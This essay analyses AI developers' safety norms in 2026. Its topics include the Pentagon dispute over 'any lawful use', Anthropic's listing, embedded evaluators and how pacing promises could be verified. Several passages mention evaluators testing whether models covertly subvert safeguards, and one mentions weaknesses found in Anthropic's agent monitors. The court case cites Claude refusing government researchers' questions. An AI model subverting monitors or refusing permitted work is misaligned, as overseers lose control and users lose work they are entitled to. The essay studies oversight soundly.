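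Sacks and Trump also object that American restraint might benefit China. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei accepts much of this. He says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American export controls on chips. He and his opponents differ mainly over whether the United States can safely give up some of its lead to work on safety. Giving up part of a lead is riskier when the lead is small, so the opponents' case is strongest if the American lead is small. Their case is weaker to the extent that racing makes accidents at American companies more likely.

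Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects to the industry designing its own supervision. He argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way. The history of the company's pledge to pause gives him some support. He adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's September plan called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he outlined a law to do so. These proposals answer Karpf's complaint about enforcement but not his objection about who should design the supervision, because the head of a regulated company had again written the first draft.

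### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture usually begins with an existing regulator. As Townhall describes it, a company that cannot repeal a law gains control over the officials who enforce it. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this standard model does not fit the AI companies. Cowen agrees, because he thinks the company heads mainly want to win in the market and controlling a regulator would be a side issue. The order of events is also unusual, since Anthropic was asking for federal supervision that did not yet exist, on terms that would let outsiders into its offices.

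Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, accepts that "regulatory capture" is the wrong term but still objects to big companies' role in making the rules. He argues that they do not need to capture rules they created. This is the better version of the charge, because a company that helps write a rule can favour itself from the start.

The charge of capture still needs evidence. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, complains that people abuse the idea, since showing that policy has moved away from the public interest requires first saying what a policy in the public interest would look like. Historians have also found that some famous stories of capture are inaccurate. For example, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, broadcasters were divided over the new radio channels they had supposedly blocked to keep out competition. Some were among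 the channels' strongest supporters, while radio engineers and manufacturers were among the opponents.

The demands of people with no AI products to sell are one rough guide to the public interest. The 50,000 signers of the superintelligence letter want much stricter limits than Amodei does. If they are right, the companies' influence is more likely to make the rules too weak than too strict. Sacks fears that the rules will crush small companies, while Karpf fears that they will barely affect large ones. A rule that required expensive paperwork and little else could do both, so a good test of any proposal is whether it would ever stop a large developer from doing something it wanted to do.

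### Does self-interest discredit the norm?

A norm can be right even if its promoter profits from it. Suffragists were not wrong to seek the vote just because they wanted it for themselves. The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Jensen Huang, who signed the White House Accord, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to developers that are racing one another. Disqualifying people for self-interest would exclude nearly everyone who understands frontier AI from the argument.

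Self-interest should change how much weight an observer gives to different kinds of evidence. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company head truly fears AI or only wants rules that hurt rivals. If 90 per cent of sincere heads would publish a warning, and so would 70 per cent of insincere ones, a warning raises the observer's confidence in the head's sincerity from 50 to just 56 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere heads would give up two months of their lead, but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would, giving it up raises that confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. An interested party can therefore be more persuasive by giving up an advantage than by making a speech. Outside campaigners can't offer this kind of evidence, because they have no model to hold back.

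By this standard the pauses and delays of 2026 count for more than the essays, though outsiders cannot tell how much the developers gave up. They also partly answer Sacks's challenge. Cowen proposes a harder test, which is to watch spending on computing power. That spending was still accelerating in September, while company heads talked of slowing down. The test isn't conclusive, since developers also use chips to serve customers and study safety, and they order them long in advance. But a developer that expected to go slowly for years would have less reason to keep buying more.

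Self-interest can also affect which kind of restraint a promoter proposes. The leading developer would stay ahead under a rule that slows every developer equally, but it would lose the most under a rule that makes it wait while the others catch up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the first kind of rule. If Anthropic supported the second kind while it was ahead, even Sacks would find it hard to call that a bid for advantage.

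## How does a developer's identity differ from a state's?

A norm is a standard of behavior for a certain kind of actor, and it has little influence on those who don't see themselves as that kind. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments adopt norms partly to be members in good standing of international society. There is no equally settled idea of a respectable AI developer. Managers at one company may think they run a safety laboratory, while managers at another think they make a popular app, so they would be ashamed of different things.

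### States and companies

| | State | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose esteem it seeks | Other governments and its own citizens | Researchers, customers, investors and officials |
| How long it lasts | Usually generations | In many cases only a few years so far |
| Who can leave | Citizens, with difficulty | Staff, customers and investors, often within days |
| What it owes | Protection and services to citizens | Profit to its owners, sometimes alongside a public purpose |
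| Who can punish it | Other states, with no authority above them | Its own government, courts, customers and lenders |

A developer's age matters because norms become habits through years of training and routine, and Anthropic is five years old. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely. Dissidents who leave a company often start a rival, which those who leave a country almost never do. They take their standards with them, which may leave the old company with fewer people to defend those standards.

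A developer can also be absorbed by another. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, it offered Dario Amodei either Altman's job or a merger with Anthropic, according to the blogger Dubach (2026) in *Two Anthropics*. Amodei declined both. If he had accepted the merger, Anthropic's two-month-old safety framework would have depended on whoever ran the combined company.

The most important difference is that a government can punish a developer, while no authority stands above a state. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years and went almost unpunished for this reason. A developer's government can take away its customers, forbid its exports or order it to supply the army. Both states and companies that want to keep a norm have to resist temptation and pressure from their equals, but a company may also have to disobey its government.

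### What each identity makes easy or hard

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that presents itself as safety-focused. Such a company can publish warnings or delay a release fairly easily, but it is harder for it to accept falling behind. Dubach summarises Anthropic's founding argument as the belief that powerful AI will arrive anyway, so careful companies have to be at the frontier when it does. Restraint that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier would therefore conflict with its identity almost as much as recklessness would. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its pledge to pause.

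An open-weight publisher, such as DeepSeek, can readily accept norms about openness, since outsiders can already run and test its models. Accepting a norm of holding back dangerous models or releasing them in stages would be much harder. Publishing its models distinguishes it from its rivals, and it cannot take a model back once it is released.

A national champion can more easily accept restraints its government already wants than limits on its own country's armed forces. Anthropic partly fits this description too. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in February, that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that was a real sacrifice, but one Washington approved of.

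Consumer platforms such as ChatGPT depend on people who can easily switch to another app, so their owners have good reason to avoid harms that users notice and fear could affect them, such as surveillance. The owners have less reason to worry about what a model does on a classified network, which users never see. They also have reason to avoid slowing down new features.

Corporate form is a poor guide to these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. That status lets their directors put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to adopt any particular limit. Yet in early 2026 they gave different answers to the same demand from the same customer.

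### Anthropic's new shareholders

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The share sale and related private placements brought in more than $107 billion, the most any company had raised by listing.

Buyers in Anthropic's IPO gained almost no formal control. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) reports that a special class of shares gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes. They own only about 10 per cent of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) lists their holdings as non-voting stock. The founders could outvote all the new shareholders if they wanted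 to slow down, or if shareholders wanted them to slow down and they refused, though in that case they would still have to deal with the trust.

Shareholders who can't give Anthropic orders can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and keep staff. It would also make the founders poorer. Amodei's 1.3 per cent was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price, so a fall of a fifth would cost him about $4 billion. Dubach notes that the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which should somewhat weaken their motive to protect the share price.

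Anthropic's bills may constrain it more than its shareholders do. According to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, one equipment lease commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic took on this obligation before it had any public shareholders. The rent averages about $12.5 billion every six months, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Revenue was only about $1.2 billion a year earlier, so the lease may soon look affordable, but only if sales keep growing. Because Anthropic must pay for the computers whether or not it uses them, it has a strong reason not to leave them idle.

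The listing could also make restraint easier, because $107 billion would pay for a delay that a poorer company could not survive. It reduced Anthropic's dependence on a few large backers, one of which is a direct competitor. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, listed in June, although The Paypers calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list. OpenAI may list in 2027, so if public shareholders made restraint impossible, soon no American frontier developer would be able to exercise it.

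Anthropic's announcement of its training delay, 11 days after the listing, is weak evidence on this question because the prospectus had already warned buyers. A costly decision that shareholders did not expect would be a better test.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a developer restricts uses that its government wants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations,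 for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Amodei defended the two limits differently. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and pointed out that much of it is legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, writing that they might prove critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to run them. This limit is therefore closer to a warning that a product isn't ready, and it should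 lapse if the product improves.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He noted that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

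At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same morning, Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

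The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also noted that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law behind it covers risks from "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerned an "adversary", so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one government agency. A safety refusal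 therefore helped to show that Claude was an unreliable supply. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

The two courts disagreed about what the government had punished. Lin thought it was Anthropic's publicity. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court's majority thought it was the company's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy. While both rulings stand, a developer may campaign for limits on military AI, but the department may exclude it from defence contracts for insisting on them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

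Anthropic had feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the ban meant for them. The injunction in March prevented much of this damage, and the company's total revenue kept growing quickly, but it has been losing defence business. Michael said in June that the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors (MeriTalk, 2026).

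### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the US Department of War on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also named three red lines, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people.

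OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's with one added, but they may bind the Defense Department less. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes them as rooted in existing law and department policy. If the law lets the government buy Americans' location records in bulk, limits based on the law may let a model analyse them. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance "misleading at best".

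OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It may have made a weaker promise than Anthropic but kept better means of holding the department to it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the company runs its models for the department only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and keeps them off devices in the field that might guide weapons. This lets OpenAI check for itself whether the department is respecting the limits. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and could rely only on its contract.

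The reaction suggests that a norm against helping a government spy on its own citizens has some support. Users moved to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT to lead Apple's App Store. The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded by publishing details of the contract and answering questions online. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and told officials that Anthropic did not deserve the designation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The norm was strong enough that OpenAI felt it had to justify the deal by professing the same limits as Anthropic, the company it was replacing, but too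 weak to make it turn the contract down.

Less is public about Google and xAI. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies, including these two. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so both companies have probably accepted "any lawful use", though either may have negotiated red lines of its own. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

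Hegseth also complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces. This is the strongest part of his case, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But refusing to sell is not a veto when the customer can buy from someone else, as the department did. Civil liberties campaigners have a different objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) blames Congress for leaving Americans' privacy "reliant on the whims of private companies". A law against the surveillance would answer both complaints, and it would bind developers regardless of how they saw themselves.

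### The spy agency and the export order

The designation did not end Anthropic's work for the national security agencies. By April, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Mythos. By June, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, according to Goldstein's (2026) article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Goldstein presumes that the targets were in China and Iran.

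Anthropic's defence terms allowed this work, but it shows how little one can learn about a company's limits from the label "safety-focused". The work is less surprising given Amodei's February statement, which begins with his belief in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their adversaries. An organisation with that belief could adopt a norm against hacking by criminals or stray agents, but would struggle to adopt one against hacking by its own government.

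Later in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Goldstein writes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. The order demanded tighter restrictions, although the government had punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models too much. In both cases, officials wanted the final say over who used the models and for what.

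The order also shows how nationality can override a company's other identities. Anthropic employs foreigners and sells to customers around the world, but its managers had to treat those people as foreigners first, whatever they thought they owed them. A norm that developers in different countries agreed on would be vulnerable to the same kind of order.

### Conviction or advertising?

Anthropic may have refused Hegseth because its leaders believed that a company like theirs does not supply such things. Or it may use safety as a selling point, in which case it will keep a limit only while the limit is profitable.

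The court record gives the first reading some support. Amodei was defending the two limits in private emails before newspapers covered the dispute, when doing so had little publicity value. When he refused in public, he risked billions of dollars in sales for an uncertain benefit. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would be unlikely if he were bluffing to keep the contract.

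But the refusal seems to have helped Anthropic with consumers, and the company had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use. The version of its safety policy without the pause pledge took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. In the same week that Anthropic risked losing a large customer to keep its remaining military limits, it dropped a pledge that could have made it fall behind other developers. Dubach thinks Amodei is sincere, but expects safety to survive at Anthropic mainly as a handicap that commercial pressure wears down.

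A narrower account of Anthropic's identity fits nearly all of this. If its leaders see it as a careful company that must stay at the frontier and help democracies defend themselves, then the NSA work, the ban on Chinese customers and the end of the pause pledge all make sense. But anyone can describe an identity that fits past decisions, so this account explains Anthropic's behavior only if it also predicts the company's next decisions.

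The two motives can also support each other. A company that has won customers and recruits by promising restraint loses more by breaking its word than one that never promised anything, so advertising its restraint gives it a reason to keep its promises. This works only when the audience would notice a breach, so restraint that nobody can see reveals more about a company's motives. Court files and departing employees may eventually show whether Anthropic turned down classified work that no customer would have heard about.

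Anthropic's latest draft of the contract, which Michael had just seen when he wrote on 4 March that the two sides were very close, could help show sooner whether the company's conviction was real. If the draft gave up the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic was yielding as the costs rose. If the department had moved towards Anthropic instead, the conviction looks real. The court's account does not show which side had moved.

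Anthropic's next decisions will also help show whether it set its two limits out of conviction or as advertising, because the appeals court has made them more expensive and shareholders can now see the lost business. A company acting from conviction should keep the limits, while one that was advertising would be more likely to narrow them quietly, perhaps by redefining "mass surveillance", than to drop them in public. The limit on autonomous weapons needs particular attention, since Anthropic can end it by declaring its models reliable. That declaration would be more credible if outsiders had tested the models first and no contract depended on the result.

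OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same demand within days of each other and chose differently, but their choices may not reflect a difference in identity. OpenAI signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which made refusing more frightening, and the department had just lost a major supplier, which made accepting more profitable. A fairer comparison would need two developers that described themselves differently and had to answer the same demand at the same time, without knowing what the other would do.

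## How can outsiders tell whether a developer is holding back?

Some promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. If a developer promises to publish a safety policy and doesn't, anyone can see that the policy is missing. But if it uses a new model for its own research after promising not to, outsiders could find out only from its staff or its computer logs. The table lists promises from easiest to hardest to check.

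| Promise | Who could notice a breach | Access they would need | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Anyone | None | Whether the company follows it |
| Withhold a release | Customers, rivals, journalists | None | Private customers and internal use |
| Safeguard a released model | Anyone who tests the model, above all specialists | An account, and ideally records of what the filters blocked | Versions without safeguards |
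| Delay a training run | Staff, evaluators on site, perhaps suppliers of computing power | Records of what the company's computers are running | The same run under another name |
| Limit internal use of a model | Staff and evaluators on site | Logs of who used the model and for what | Forbidden work labelled as safety research |

Promises about training and internal use matter most for pacing, because a developer can become more capable without selling anything. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found that unreleased models were helping to speed up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who judged Anthropic's pace by its products would have missed all three.

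It is hard to verify that a developer has delayed a training run, partly because there is no agreed definition of a run. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, and a large enough experiment could achieve much of what the postponed run was meant to achieve. Counting chips or inspecting a data centre would show how much computing power a developer has, but not how the developer is using it.

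### How likely must discovery be?

Suppose a developer gains 10, in any units, from a secret breach, but loses 40 in customers, staff and goodwill if the breach is discovered. If *p* is the probability of discovery, the developer's expected gain from cheating is 10 − 40*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds one in four. If discovery also makes the developer give up what it gained, the threshold falls to one in five.

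Even a weak check can deter a breach that has to last a long time. If a check has a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach in any month, the chance that it misses the breach for six months running is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. The chance of finding it within six months is therefore about 47 per cent, well above the 25 per cent needed here. The chance falls to 27 per cent over three months, which is just enough, and to 19 per cent over two months, which is too low.

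Anthropic's promise to keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days is harder to verify, because the same check would catch a breach in progress only about 5 per cent of the time. Evaluators would have to review the logs afterwards and trust that the logs were complete.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the odds, cares only about the average result and loses the same amount no matter when the breach is discovered. It also assumes that each month's check has an independent chance of finding the breach, which is often wrong. Evaluators who don't know that a computing cluster exists will miss it every month.

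These assumptions fail if a short period of secret training, say two months, would put a developer permanently ahead. The breach might then be worth 60 instead of 10, and even certain discovery, with a penalty of 40, would not deter the developer. The penalty may also shrink, since customers and governments would find it hard to punish the only company that had what they wanted. Detection would then help only if it came early enough for someone to stop the training.

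For most promises about pace, a developer probably already loses little if it is caught cheating. The White House Accord sets no penalty, and if a developer caught cheating lost 12 instead of 40, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83 per cent to deter it. Anthropic's share prospectus also gives investors little to enforce. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the prospectus warns that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

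Checks can also wrongly flag honest developers. If a check has a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly flagging an honest developer, ten honest developers have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If each developer's promise depends on the others keeping theirs, one false alarm could release all ten from their promises.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote connection, much as a customer would. This let them learn what a model could do, but little about how its developer trained, used or monitored it. Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can see much more of this.

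*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

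Dario Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to permanent arrangements of this kind, and Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI the same day.

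Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers; Transluce, which tests how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them.

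| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; publishes without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model abilities and behaviour | Anthropic pays; narrower access than METR's |
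| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert safeguards | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | A broader second assessment is still under discussion |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

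Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR assess their internal AI agents in a pilot early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But Google, Meta and xAI have not announced an arrangement like Anthropic's, and neither has any Chinese developer. Among ten developers, the practice has spread from one company to one other, which adopted a weaker version.

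### What the evaluators may see and publish

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their basic technical design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It will, however, consider sharing the architecture when the need is great. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the same material.

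Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material. These terms took some bargaining. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic later became more flexible.

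OpenAI's terms are stricter. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also means the public might not learn about a broken promise that an employee reports to Apollo.

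In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators work on short pilots, cannot read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain people. None of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, and they probably do meet its requirement for an outside auditor or evaluator.

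### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic does pay Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company it examines. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but embarrassing Anthropic could damage the partnership.

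Neither developer has publicly explained who can dismiss an evaluator, or on what grounds. Both chose their evaluators and no law requires them to keep any of them, so presumably either could let an agreement lapse. OpenAI would not need to dismiss Apollo, because Apollo's work ends after four months. An evaluator who hopes to be rehired has a reason to soften its criticism. Charnock and colleagues propose making the work continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and in the worst cases to the government. It would be easy to add a rule that only such a body can end an evaluator's appointment, and that it must publish its reasons.

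### What they have found so far

The new embedded teams have had little time to report. The best evidence of what outsiders can learn comes from METR's study of 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded programme. For eleven weeks METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that number too.

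METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. It had already shown in May that it was willing to criticize its host, when METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in an earlier risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse.

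However, readers cannot check the November findings themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

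Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood. Cotra would have had little basis for asking whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold without access to unreleased models.

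### Audits, incidents and whistleblowers

A company audit compares a developer's records with a written standard, usually at fixed intervals. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. An audit can catch an old breach that an embedded evaluator was not there to see, if the records survive. But where the company writes the standard, an auditor can only check whether it follows its own rules, however lax. A yearly audit may also find a breach only after the developer has released several more models.

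Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) combines the two approaches. The developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators inside the company try to disprove them. Apollo will test four such claims in its OpenAI project, including that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. The same method would suit promises about pace. For example, someone with access to the computing records could confirm or refute the claim "We did not start pretraining before January" in an afternoon.

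Incident disclosure works best when a breach has a victim who can report it. Hugging Face noticed the intruder in its systems and had every reason to announce it. When a company secretly resumes a training run, nobody outside the company is harmed at the time, so no one comes forward. Disclosure can therefore support a norm against letting AI agents stray into hacking much better than it can support a norm of pacing development.

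Whistleblowers can reveal what no outsider would think to look for. Suppose 100 people know about a secret training run and each, independently, has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it within a year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 63 per cent. If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A large training run needs many engineers, so it is harder to hide than a decision by a few researchers to use a model they had promised not to use.

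If fear halved each person's chance of speaking, the 63 per cent would drop to 39. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but they could frighten the remaining staff about as much either way, and embedded evaluators depend on those staff to tell them where to look. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

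### Can one number measure the pace?

Even an honest developer needs a way to show how fast it is advancing. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman included it in a larger proposal. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do.

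*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. An outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken it until it was too late. Numerical thresholds would be easier to check.

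A language model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To score the model, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and average this over a long test text. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

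OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent. An OpenAI model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He therefore wants developers to agree not to go below a certain level until they have reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning models write before they answer.

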